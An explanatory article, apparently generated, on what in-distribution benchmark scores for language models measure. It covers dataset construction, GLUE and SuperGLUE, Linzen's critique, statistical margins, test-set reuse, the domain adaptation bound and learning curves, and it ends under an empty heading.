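# In-distribution benchmark scores for language models: what they measure and what they miss about robustness

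## What language benchmarks measure and why held-out scores became the standard

An in-distribution score is a language model's result on test examples that come from the same source as its training examples. To obtain one, researchers collect examples of a task, set some aside at random, train the model on the rest, and count how many of the held-out examples it gets right. From the late 1980s until about 2020, most claims of progress in language processing relied on such scores. A high score shows that the model handles further examples of the same sort. Studies have reached seemingly contradictory conclusions about how well it also predicts the model's behaviour on examples that other people wrote for other purposes.

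A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add the condition that a research community has adopted the dataset and metric as its shared framework for comparing methods. An out-of-distribution score is a score on items for the same task that came from a different process. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Robustness is how well performance holds up under a stated change in the input or its source. A model can handle spelling mistakes well and a new subject badly, so calling it robust means little without naming the change.

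Several other terms recur in the research:

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | The first training stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus |
| Fine-tuning | Further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task |
| In-context learning | Showing a model a few worked examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters |
| Shortcut | A pattern that predicts the right answer in one dataset but is not part of the task |
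| Challenge set | A test set in which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers |
| Contamination | The presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data |
| Learning curve | A plot or formula relating performance to the amount of training data |
| Effective robustness | Out-of-distribution performance above what a model's in-distribution score predicts from the trend across other models |

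### Three tasks and their scoring

In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from its dataset, SNLI, in which the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" is labelled as entailing the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

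In extractive question answering, the model must find the answer to a question within a passage of text. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the task with an encyclopedia passage stating that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

Sentiment classification is a simpler task in which the model reads a sentence and labels it positive or negative. The standard dataset, SST-2, consists of sentences from movie reviews with human judgements of their sentiment. An invented example in the same format is "Two fine actors cannot rescue this tired plot", labelled negative.

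For NLI and sentiment, the usual score is accuracy, the share of items labeled correctly. In question answering, two people can mark slightly different stretches of text and both be right, so Rajpurkar and colleagues report a more forgiving score, F1, alongside exact match. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 measures word overlap. It combines precision P (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer) as 2PR/(P + R). If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough", the scorer ignores the article "the", which leaves four words, two of them correct. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale of 0 to 100, while exact match is zero.

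### How researchers build a benchmark

SNLI is a classic example of the procedure. Bowman and colleagues started from a collection of photo captions and hired about 2,500 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw each caption without its photo and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The instructions used "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example, with "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. The finished dataset had 570,152 sentence pairs, split nearly equally among the three labels because workers wrote one sentence of each type for every caption.

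For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label. A label became the official, or "gold", label if at least three of the five people involved had chosen it. About 98% of these pairs received a gold label, though all five people agreed on only 58%. Some of the remaining error on such a benchmark therefore comes from the task and its labels, and no model can be expected to remove it.

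Bowman and colleagues then divided the pairs into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development (the set on which researchers compare design choices) and 10,000 for the final test. The split was not completely random, because they kept all the pairs from one caption in the same part. Otherwise, a model could be tested on a caption it had already seen in training with a different hypothesis. This rule separates captions but not the workers who wrote the hypotheses. With an average of roughly 228 pairs per worker, the same writers' habits must appear in both the training and the test data, and those habits are one source of shortcuts.

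Researchers use held-out items because a score on the training data mixes what a model has memorised with what it can apply to a new item. In early work, Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier whose features included individual words and word pairs. It correctly labelled 99.7% of the sentence pairs in its training data and 78.2% of those in the test data. Rajpurkar and colleagues found a wider gap on SQuAD, where their logistic regression model reached an F1 of 91.7 on the training questions and 51.0 on the development questions.

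Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD in much the same way. They sampled 536 articles from the 10,000 most prominent on English Wikipedia, cut them into 23,215 paragraphs, and randomly assigned whole articles to training (80%), development (10%) and test (10%). Workers wrote up to five questions per paragraph, 107,785 in total, and highlighted the answers. They were reminded to use their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. At the suggested pace of four minutes a paragraph and the stated wage of $9 an hour, writing the questions would have cost about $14,000, excluding platform fees and the extra answers other workers supplied for the development and test sets.

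SNLI was limited by its reliance on photo captions, which describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) point out in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that it contains hardly any reasoning about time, belief or possibility. Their replacement, MultiNLI, takes its premises from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, government reports, travel guides and fiction. All ten appear in the test data but only five in the training data, so a model gets a "matched" score on the familiar genres and a "mismatched" score on the unfamiliar ones. The split was a deliberate attempt to build a distribution shift into a standard benchmark.

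The change of genre barely affected accuracy. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM, one of the best NLI networks of the time, on MultiNLI, and it scored 72.3% on matched items and 72.1% on mismatched ones. The same model scored only 60.7% on the SNLI test set, 26 points below the 86.7% reached by a copy trained on SNLI itself. The comparison doesn't show which difference between the datasets caused this gap, since the subject matter, the workers, the hiring platform and the number of training pairs all changed together. But it does show that "unfamiliar data" can mean very different things. In the mismatched set, only the source of the premises was new, and the same pool of workers had written all of MultiNLI's hypotheses under closely similar instructions.

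### GLUE, SuperGLUE and the average score

By 2018 there were many such datasets, and a method could do well on one while failing on another. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks into one benchmark, including MultiNLI, SST-2, a version of SQuAD recast as sentence pairs, and tests of paraphrase and grammaticality. Research groups ran their systems on the test items and uploaded the answers to a website, which returned a score for each task and an overall average. The correct test labels for several of the tasks had never been public.

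GLUE appeared just as pretraining began to improve results, and scores rose quickly. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) report in *SuperGLUE* that the strongest baseline using neither multitask learning nor pretraining beyond individual words averaged 63.7. OpenAI's first GPT model reached 72.8 and Google's BERT 80.2. By July 2019, a little over a year after GLUE's release, the best system scored 88.4, above an estimate of 87.1 for non-expert humans, and the benchmark was no longer useful for telling strong systems apart.

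SuperGLUE was the harder successor to GLUE. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues received about 30 task proposals from a public call and dropped the tasks that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without extensive training. The final benchmark had eight tasks, two of them from GLUE. BERT averaged 69.0, a version with extra training on related datasets averaged 71.5, and human performance was estimated at 89.8.

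Both benchmarks weight every task equally. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues say they had no fair criterion for any other weighting. GLUE's smallest test set, a pronoun puzzle called WNLI, has 146 items, and its largest, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, has about 391,000. One WNLI item therefore moves the headline score by about 0.08 points, some 2,700 times as much as one Quora item. For a long time hardly any system made progress on WNLI, and many groups submitted the most common label for every item, so one of the nine task scores averaged into their headline score came from a constant guess.

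An average also hides failures on individual tasks. BERT averaged 69.0 on SuperGLUE, but on the benchmark's pronoun task it scored 64.3%, slightly below the 65.1% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. People scored 100%. GLUE included a diagnostic set of 1,100 NLI items that experts wrote to test particular features of language, such as double negation and quantifiers. Scores on this set are scaled so that uninformed guessing earns 0 and perfect performance earns 1. The best systems scored 0.42 on it, against 0.80 for people, even after they had passed the human estimate on the GLUE average.

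Those two human figures are not quite comparable, because the 0.80 comes from six language researchers and the 87.1 from non-experts. But the gap remained in a fairer comparison for SuperGLUE, where crowdworkers scored 0.77 on a two-label version of the same diagnostic items and the best baseline scored 0.38. It is less clear what the gap means, because Wang, Singh and colleagues picked the items by hand and warn that results on them should not stand in for general performance. The diagnostic set is good evidence that the average had missed some specific weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to how often those weaknesses matter in ordinary text.

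GLUE scores are also only roughly in-distribution. Wang, Singh and colleagues combine text from familiar and unfamiliar sources in the grammaticality test set, count both the in-domain and cross-domain halves of MultiNLI, and note that the Quora test set has a different balance of labels from its training set. The overall score averages these tasks with others that use ordinary random splits, so a reader needs the task-by-task results to separate them.

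A final score doesn't show how much training data the model needed to reach it. In *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) accept that held-out scores measure something essential, the ability to generalize from experience to new inputs. They object that a model that reaches 90% after a hundred examples ranks below one that needs a million to reach 92%. They propose a measure called online codelength, which is computed by giving the model the training data in instalments and adding up how poorly it predicts the labels in each instalment before training on it. A model that learns quickly therefore has a shorter codelength. When they trained BERT on other labelled tasks before SQuAD, its final F1 on SQuAD rose only from 86.5 to 87.1, while its codelength fell from 102.4 to 31.7 kilobits. Part of that fall occurred because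 some of the earlier tasks were also question answering and had already taught the model the format. Even so, a ranking by F1 would treat the two versions as nearly the same.

### Where the design came from

Public competitions that test systems on held-out data began as a response to a loss of trust in language research. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, traces this loss of trust to John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee whose report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he published a letter that did similar damage to speech recognition. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" and complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and taught nobody anything.

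Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, responded with an engineering approach in which his group compared algorithms on stable training and test sets, using a fixed metric that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, and turned this practice into a contest between research groups that all used the same data and scoring. According to Liberman, the agency's main motive at first was to convince sceptics that it would not waste money on glamour again. Many researchers complained that the constant testing felt like being back in kindergarten.

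Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year came to accept benchmarks. Ready-made tasks and data let small groups take part, and steady gains on a fixed test gave funders a reason to continue for decades before any profitable product existed. *Fairness and machine learning*, a 2021 textbook, describes how the former objectors began to evaluate themselves every hour, making small changes and keeping whatever raised the score. TIMIT, a speech dataset first prototyped in 1988, already had the split into training and test data that later benchmarks share. The Linguistic Data Consortium was founded in 1992, according to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), to relieve the shortage of shareable data that was holding the field back.

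The statistician Donoho (2017) calls this arrangement the Common Task Framework. It needs public training data, competitors who all try to infer a prediction rule from that data, and a referee who runs each rule on test data the competitors cannot see. Donoho regards it as the crucial and underrated reason for the success of predictive modelling. Liberman's account supports him, at least for speech recognition and translation, which both became usable through many small improvements without any major breakthrough.

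Testing on a held-out dataset costs much less than using a panel of expert judges, and it leaves little room to dispute the scoring. It also fits the usual mathematical assumption in machine learning that training and test items are independent draws from one source. A random split makes that assumption approximately true within the dataset, but it doesn't show whether the dataset resembles what users will later type.

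Raji and colleagues argue that this last gap widened as the method spread. Speech recognition was a narrow task, and a test on held-out recordings looked much like the job the software would eventually do. "General language understanding" corresponds to no such job. In their view, the choice of tasks in GLUE reflects convenience rather than a theory of what understanding consists of. SuperGLUE's selection rules partly support this view. A task needed existing public training data, a simple format, an automatic metric and room for improvement over BERT, and the rules excluded anything that called for specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. These rules are sensible for a contest, but the resulting average describes only the eight tasks that met them, and a claim about English in general needs further evidence.

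### Linzen's critique

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, named this procedure Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed (PAID) evaluation. A group pretrains a model on a corpus of any size, fine-tunes it on the training part of a benchmark, and tests it on a held-out part from the same distribution. Linzen objects both to allowing any pretraining corpus and to testing on the same distribution used for fine-tuning.

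"Pretraining-agnostic" means that the leaderboard ranks models without regard to how much text they were trained on. T5, a later Google system, averaged 88.9 on SuperGLUE, within a point of the human estimate and about 20 points above BERT. Linzen attributes the gain mainly to scale, including a far larger pretraining corpus, and sees no significant new modelling idea behind it. The leaderboard therefore compares combinations of design, data and computing budget. A design that learned well from the amount of language a child hears would score below T5 and attract no attention.

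The objection to identically distributed training and test data is the one that bears on robustness. With a random split, any regularity in the training data, including those crowdworkers introduced by accident, also holds approximately in the test data. A model that relies on such a regularity loses no points on the test, so the score doesn't show whether the model performs the task as its designers intended. This follows from how the data are split, but whether real models rely on such regularities is an empirical question, for which Linzen cites earlier studies.

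He would keep leaderboards, because he concedes that a single number everyone tries to raise can usefully divide the work between groups that build benchmarks, groups that propose methods, and groups with the engineering skill and hardware to train large models. He also accepts that the current rankings may help an engineer choose a ready-made component. But he argues that the division of labour had broken down: well-equipped groups competed for PAID scores, while others documented the same models' unreliable behaviour in papers that had no influence on what anyone built next. The force of his critique depends on accepting his goal of a system that learns and generalises as people do. It matters less to someone who only wants good results on text like the training text.

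Linzen adds in a footnote that the popular comparisons between models and human annotators are arguably unfair to the humans. The model has trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from the process that generated the test items, while the annotators have had only brief instructions and must rely on their general knowledge of the language. He imagines repeating the comparison after giving people the same amount of practice.

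SQuAD's human F1 of 86.8 comes from treating one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as the references. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that most mismatches concern whether to include an inessential phrase. A model trained on tens of thousands of questions can learn where these workers tend to end an answer, and so exceed the human score without reading any better than they do. This is less of a concern for most of SuperGLUE, where all but one of the tasks have fewer than 10,000 training items and one has only 250.

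### What "in-distribution" means for prompted models

PAID describes the models of 2018 to 2020 well. In 2026, researchers usually test a large language model without fine-tuning it on the benchmark. They give it instructions, perhaps with a few worked examples, and score its answers. Many current benchmarks contain only test items. Older ones are still used, but in a different way. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tests large language models on the development sets of SNLI and MultiNLI, which researchers once used to tune models during training.

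"In-distribution" originally meant that test items came from the same source as the benchmark's training split. That definition cannot apply to a benchmark with no training split. People still call the test items in such a benchmark in-distribution, and they can mean at least three things by it.

| Test items are in-distribution if they ... | To check this, one needs |
| --- | --- |
| come from the same source as the fine-tuning data | The published split of the dataset |
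| resemble the text in the pretraining corpus | Access to the corpus and a way to measure resemblance |
| resemble the tasks the model practised in later training | The developer's list of those tasks |

"Later training" here means the training developers do after pretraining. They train the model on instructions paired with good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and by trial and error on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming.

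A single item can be in-distribution in one of the three senses but not in another. The soccer pair from SNLI is in-distribution in the strict sense for a model fine-tuned on SNLI's training set. For a prompted model, the item is probably close to the pretraining text, because its sentences are ordinary English of a kind that any large web corpus contains. Labelling a sentence pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral is much rarer in ordinary writing. The model's later training may have included thousands of examples of this task, if the developer used public NLI datasets, or none. When the prompt includes a few worked examples from SNLI's training set, the item is also in-distribution in the strict sense to a small degree.

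Only the strict sense gives a yes-or-no answer that an outsider can check. The others are matters of degree, and developers of leading commercial models do not generally publish their training data in full. When a model does well on one benchmark and badly on another, an outsider often cannot tell whether the second was harder or just less similar to the model's training data. The extreme case of similarity is contamination, where the test item itself was in the training data.

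Linzen proposed that benchmarks be used only for testing, and that models learn each task from a separate dataset or a handful of examples. Prompted evaluation looks like that proposal in practice, and it weakens his point about unfair comparisons with humans, since the model need not have seen any examples from the benchmark. But he paired it with a proposal for a standard pretraining corpus of moderate size, which commercial developers have not adopted. The training sets of SNLI, MultiNLI and SQuAD are free to download, so a developer can include them in later training. The resulting model then has the same advantage over human annotators as the fine-tuned models of 2019, but without a published split that shows it.

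## Theory: what a held-out test score guarantees

Statistics gives one firm guarantee about a test score, provided the model is already fixed and the n test items are independent draws from a single source. The guarantee doesn't involve the training data, so it applies to both fine-tuned and prompted models. The model's true accuracy is the share of items it would get right given an unlimited number from that source. If the training data also came from that source, this is the model's true in-distribution accuracy.

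### One model, then a thousand

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the probability that the test score misses the true accuracy by more than e:

P(|test score − true accuracy| > e) ≤ 2exp(−2ne²)

Here exp is the exponential function and e is a fraction, so 0.01 means one percentage point. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for e gives the margin that holds with 95% probability, √(ln 40 / (2n)). The margin is about 1.4 points for 10,000 items, the size of SNLI's test set, 4.3 points for 1,000 items, and 11 points for the 146 items of WNLI. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

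These margins are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any accuracy. Scores near 90% vary less from sample to sample than scores near 50%, and the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.6 points for a model with 90% accuracy on 10,000 items. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) reports an average margin of 0.6 F1 points on a new set of 7,938 questions, where Hoeffding's inequality would give 1.5.

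Independence is harder to satisfy. SQuAD's test set has 9,533 questions, but they come from only 46 articles, and a model that struggles with one article will probably miss several questions about it. If a model always got either all or none of an article's questions right, the test would amount to 46 items and the margin would be about 20 points. The real margin is larger than it would be for 9,533 independent questions, but presumably much closer to that figure than to 20 points.

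Comparing two models requires a different calculation because both have answered the same items. Suppose one scores 90.5% and the other 90.0% on 10,000 items, a difference of 50 items. If only the first model is right on 125 items and only the second is right on 75, the difference is about 3.5 times its standard error and is unlikely to be luck. If those counts are 650 and 600, the difference is only 1.4 times its standard error, and luck is a reasonable explanation. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, ran a paired test of this kind on the top ten entries in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that only the entries ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the winner. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found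 that only 16% used statistical tests in their comparisons.

When many models are tested, some will score well by chance. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) cites a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one passes the test for significance. The correction is simple if the list of k models is fixed before anyone looks at the test set. The chance that at least one score misses by more than e is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2k·exp(−2ne²), and the 95% margin becomes √(ln(40k) / 2n).

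| Test items | One model | 1,000 models fixed in advance | 1,000,000 models fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 7.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points | 3.0 points |

The margin in each cell holds for every model on the list at once, so a researcher can pick the best scorer and still trust its score to within that margin. The margin grows very slowly with k because k appears only inside a logarithm.

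### Reusing the test set

Researchers rarely fix the list of models in advance. They test a model, look at its score, and use that score to guide the next model. The next model then depends on the test items, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. The resulting inflation of scores is called adaptive overfitting. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, compares how much data the two situations require. If an analyst chooses m questions in advance, the number of items needed to answer them all accurately grows with the logarithm of m. If each question may depend on earlier answers, using fresh items for every question is safe, but the number of items needed grows in proportion to m.

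The difference comes from the number of models that might have been built. Suppose a researcher asks only whether each new model beats the current best, and uses the answer to choose what to try next. After 20 answers there are about a million possible final models, one for each sequence of yes and no. The table's margin of 3.0 points for 10,000 items holds for all of them. After 1,000 answers there are 2 to the power of 1,000 possibilities, and the margin is about 19 points. The researcher has still built only about a thousand models, but the guarantee must cover every model that other answers would have led to.

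Blum and Hardt show that a competitor can exploit much of this slack without learning anything about the task. On a task with two labels, the competitor submits k sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item. Each kept set agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 1,000 submissions on 10,000 items, the best single set would score about 51.6%, while the majority vote would score about 57%, by a normal approximation. The vote's true accuracy is still 50%, because it is only guessing on new items.

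The inflation is proportional to √(k/n). In a simulation with 12,000 random labels, Blum and Hardt used 4,000 for a public leaderboard and attacked it in this way. The leaderboard score rose well above chance, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that the largest possible inflation shrinks as the number of classes rises, so a three-label NLI test is somewhat safer than a two-label sentiment test of the same size.

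One remedy is Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a five-point step, the score can improve at most about 20 times, however many models the competitor submits, so the published scores reveal little about the hidden labels. The proven margin is still wide. For 1,000 submissions on 10,000 items, it is about 16 points even with a well-chosen step, though it rises only to about 18 for 100,000 submissions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate at which the error shrinks with test size n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). In the simulated attack, the Ladder did far better than its guarantee, inflating the score no more than the luckiest of k random guesses would.

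*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a related method, Thresholdout, for an analyst who can use the training data freely but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm. If a model does about as well on both, the algorithm confirms this without giving a number. If the model has overfitted the training data, the algorithm returns a noisy estimate of its held-out performance. The noise is added using differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a dataset while revealing almost nothing about any single record. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst does not overfit too often.

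These results concern the worst case, and ordinary researchers are not trying to decode the test labels. Blum and Hardt suggest that a researcher who only checks whether a new model is clearly better than the last one is in effect running the Ladder by hand. That could explain why reusing a test set often does little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found little adaptive overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. But this does not guarantee that reuse will be harmless, so it is no substitute for a fresh test set.

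Contamination also breaks the assumption that the model is independent of the test items, because some of those items were in its training data. The formula's margin of error does not account for this dependence, even if nobody has ever looked at a score.

### Splitting a score difference into three gaps

When a model scores lower on a new test set than on the old one, reuse is only one possible cause. Miller and colleagues separate the causes by adding and subtracting the model's true accuracy on the source of each set. Written with scores instead of their losses, the identity is:

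old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on old source) + (true accuracy on old source − true accuracy on new source) + (true accuracy on new source − new score)

The two true accuracies cancel, so the equation holds for any model and any pair of test sets. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which the old score overstates the model's true accuracy. The second is the distribution gap, the change in true accuracy between the two sources. The third is the sampling gap, which Miller and colleagues call the generalization gap. It is the error due to chance in which examples the new set contains.

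Suppose a model scores 92.0% on the old test set and 87.0% on the new one, and that its true accuracies on the distributions behind them are 91.0% and 87.5%. The five-point drop then consists of an adaptivity gap of 1.0 points, a distribution gap of 3.5 and a sampling gap of 0.5. Nobody can observe the true accuracies, so a researcher sees only the total drop and has to design the experiment to separate its parts.

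A large new test set keeps the sampling gap small, because the model's builders have never seen the new items and Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies. Researchers estimate the adaptivity gap by collecting new items with the original procedure, which should bring the distribution gap close to zero. They estimate the distribution gap by changing the source of the text and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. Miller and colleagues did both for SQuAD, with new passages from Wikipedia and from three other sources.

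The two gaps can never be separated completely. The adaptivity gap includes ordinary luck with the old test set, which would exist even without reuse. A new collection also always differs a little from the original. If the new questions are slightly easier, a negative distribution gap can cancel out a positive adaptivity gap of the same size. Comparing many models helps, because their builders had different amounts of contact with the test set. If adaptive overfitting were serious, later models should lose more on the new questions than earlier ones.

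### Why the guarantee stops at the test source

Even a perfect estimate of in-distribution accuracy does not determine a model's accuracy on a different distribution. An invented example with two labels shows how large the gap between the two can be. In a collection of movie reviews, 90% of positive reviews name the director, but only 10% of negative reviews do. Model A labels a review positive if it names the director and negative otherwise. Model B uses the content of the review and labels 85% of reviews correctly, and its errors are unrelated to whether the director is named. Model C behaves like A on a random half of the reviews and like B on the rest.

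| Share of reviews on which the shortcut is right | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% (in-distribution) | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 85% | 67.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 85% | 47.5% |

The middle row could represent a website where critics name the director in half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. In the last row, critics name directors mostly to blame them. B's score is constant on the assumption that the new reviews are no harder to read than the old ones, which isolates the effect of the shortcut.

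The in-distribution result is correct. A is better than B on reviews from the original collection, and with 10,000 test items the five-point lead is far larger than the margins of error. A million items would only make the lead more certain. But A's score depends on both how much the model relies on the shortcut and how often the shortcut is right, and the second is fixed when all the test items come from the same source.

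The example also shows that a high in-distribution score is not in itself a bad sign. A model that uses the shortcut on a share r of the items and reads the rest scores r × p + (1 − r) × 85%, where p is how often the shortcut is right. When p is 90%, the score rises as the model relies more on the shortcut, so the model with the highest in-distribution score does worst on the other two websites. Some researchers have observed such inverse correlations in real models. If p were 70% in the original collection, A would score 70%, C 77.5% and B 85%, so the most robust model would rank first in-distribution. The direction of the correlation depends on whether the shortcut is right more often than the model is when it reads the item.

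In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), a book on why benchmarks have worked as well as they have, Hardt argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, more than the scores. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he notes that researchers published their test sets online, although statistical theory called for keeping them secret. Absolute scores did not carry over from one image dataset to another, but the order of the models largely did, even on a dataset of noisy web images built to be as unlike the original as possible. This is an empirical finding about particular models and datasets. No theorem guarantees it, since A and B change places as soon as the shortcut weakens. Hardt doubts that it extends to language models, because some may have trained on much more material resembling the test than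 others. He proposes fine-tuning all of them on the same task data before comparing them.

### The domain adaptation bound

There is a theorem that does connect accuracy on one source with accuracy on another. Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010, in work on domain adaptation, the problem of training a model on one kind of data (the source domain, S) for use on another (the target domain, T). In words, a model's error on the target is at most its error on the source, plus a measure of how different the two domains look, plus the error that even the best single model would make on the two together. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), a language-processing paper that builds on the theorem, gives it in this form, apart from the letter for the last term:

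ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Here h is the model, ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are its true error rates on the two domains, and H is the family of models from which the training method chooses. The term ½ d_HΔH(S, T) is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the pair disagrees on one domain and how often it disagrees on the other. (*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) leaves a factor of two out of its definition of d, so its d is already this difference.) The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any one model in H can achieve.

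To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree more often on the target than on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these limits gives the bound.

In the movie review example, suppose H contains only models A and B, and the target is the website where the shortcut is right 10% of the time. A and B disagree when exactly one of them is right, which happens on 22% of source reviews and 78% of target reviews, a difference of 56 percentage points. B has the smaller combined error across the two domains, 15% on each, so λ is 30%.

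| Model | Source error | Upper limit on target error | Actual target error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 10 + 56 + 30 = 96% | 90% |
| B | 15% | 15 + 56 + 30 = 101% | 15% |

The bound is nearly exact for A, but for B it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing, even though B loses no accuracy on the new website. The two added terms are the same for every model in H, so they must be large enough for the worst one. The bound therefore always ranks models by their in-distribution scores, which is the wrong order here.

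The bound is even looser for real neural networks because H is enormous. H may well contain two models that agree on all text resembling an encyclopedia article and disagree on all text resembling a product review. The difference term is then close to 1, and the bound permits an error rate of 100%. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes this term as measuring the "incapacity" of the models in H to detect the difference between the domains. A modern language model can easily distinguish an encyclopedia from a shopping site. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* notes that the term is also hard to estimate, since it requires searching the whole family for the most extreme pair of models.

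The theorem has been more useful as a guide to training. *UDALM* (2021) explains how it motivates domain adversarial training, in which a model learns internal features that are similar across the two domains while keeping source error low. This addresses only two of the three terms. The third, λ, is large if no single model does well on both domains, and training on the source alone then cannot be expected to produce a good target model. Estimating λ usually requires at least some labelled target data, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). With enough labelled target data, one can instead score the model directly and use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error.

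## Learning curves: how scores change with the amount of training data

A learning curve shows how a model's held-out score changes with the amount of training data. To plot one, researchers train the same kind of model on samples of increasing size and test each version on the same held-out items. These items usually come from the same source as the training data, so an improving curve doesn't by itself show that more data helps under a distribution shift.

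### Labelled examples and pretraining text

A fine-tuned language model has two learning curves. One shows how its score changes with the number of labelled examples, typically thousands or hundreds of thousands, and the other shows how it changes with the amount of pretraining text, measured in words or in tokens (words and word fragments).

Yogatama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and an older pretrained network, ELMo, on increasingly large samples of labelled examples from SQuAD and MultiNLI, without changing their pretraining. On both tasks, both models came close to their final scores after about 40,000 examples. The remaining 50,000 examples in SQuAD and 360,000 in MultiNLI improved the scores much less.

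A network with BERT's design but no pretraining did poorly on SQuAD even when trained on the full set of nearly 90,000 labelled questions. It reached an F1 of 14.9, compared with 86.5 for the pretrained BERT. Trained on the full MultiNLI training set, it reached an accuracy of 66.3%.

### The power law with a floor

Studies of pretraining usually plot prediction loss instead of accuracy. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. Researchers average this loss, measured in nats, over many tokens. An average loss of 2 nats means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

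This loss is also an in-distribution score, because the test text comes from the same corpus as the training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses the loss during training as its estimate of test loss. This works because no model was trained on the same text twice, so the loss on each batch was measured before the model had learned from that text.

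A simple formula often describes how loss falls as the amount of data D grows:

L(D) = E + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, "She ordered a cup of" could continue with "tea" or "coffee". The second term, B/D^b, is the part of the loss that more data can reduce. B sets its size, and the exponent b sets how quickly it shrinks as D grows.

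Halving the reducible part takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. If b is 0.28, that is about 12 times the data, and if b is 0.37, about 6.5 times. The next halving takes the same factor, so cutting the reducible part to a quarter takes about 140 times the original data in the first case and 42 times in the second.

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, the reducible part is a straight line with slope −b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length work on deep learning theory, calls the law a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental settings. No theorem guarantees that the line stays straight beyond the measured range.

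### How the estimates developed

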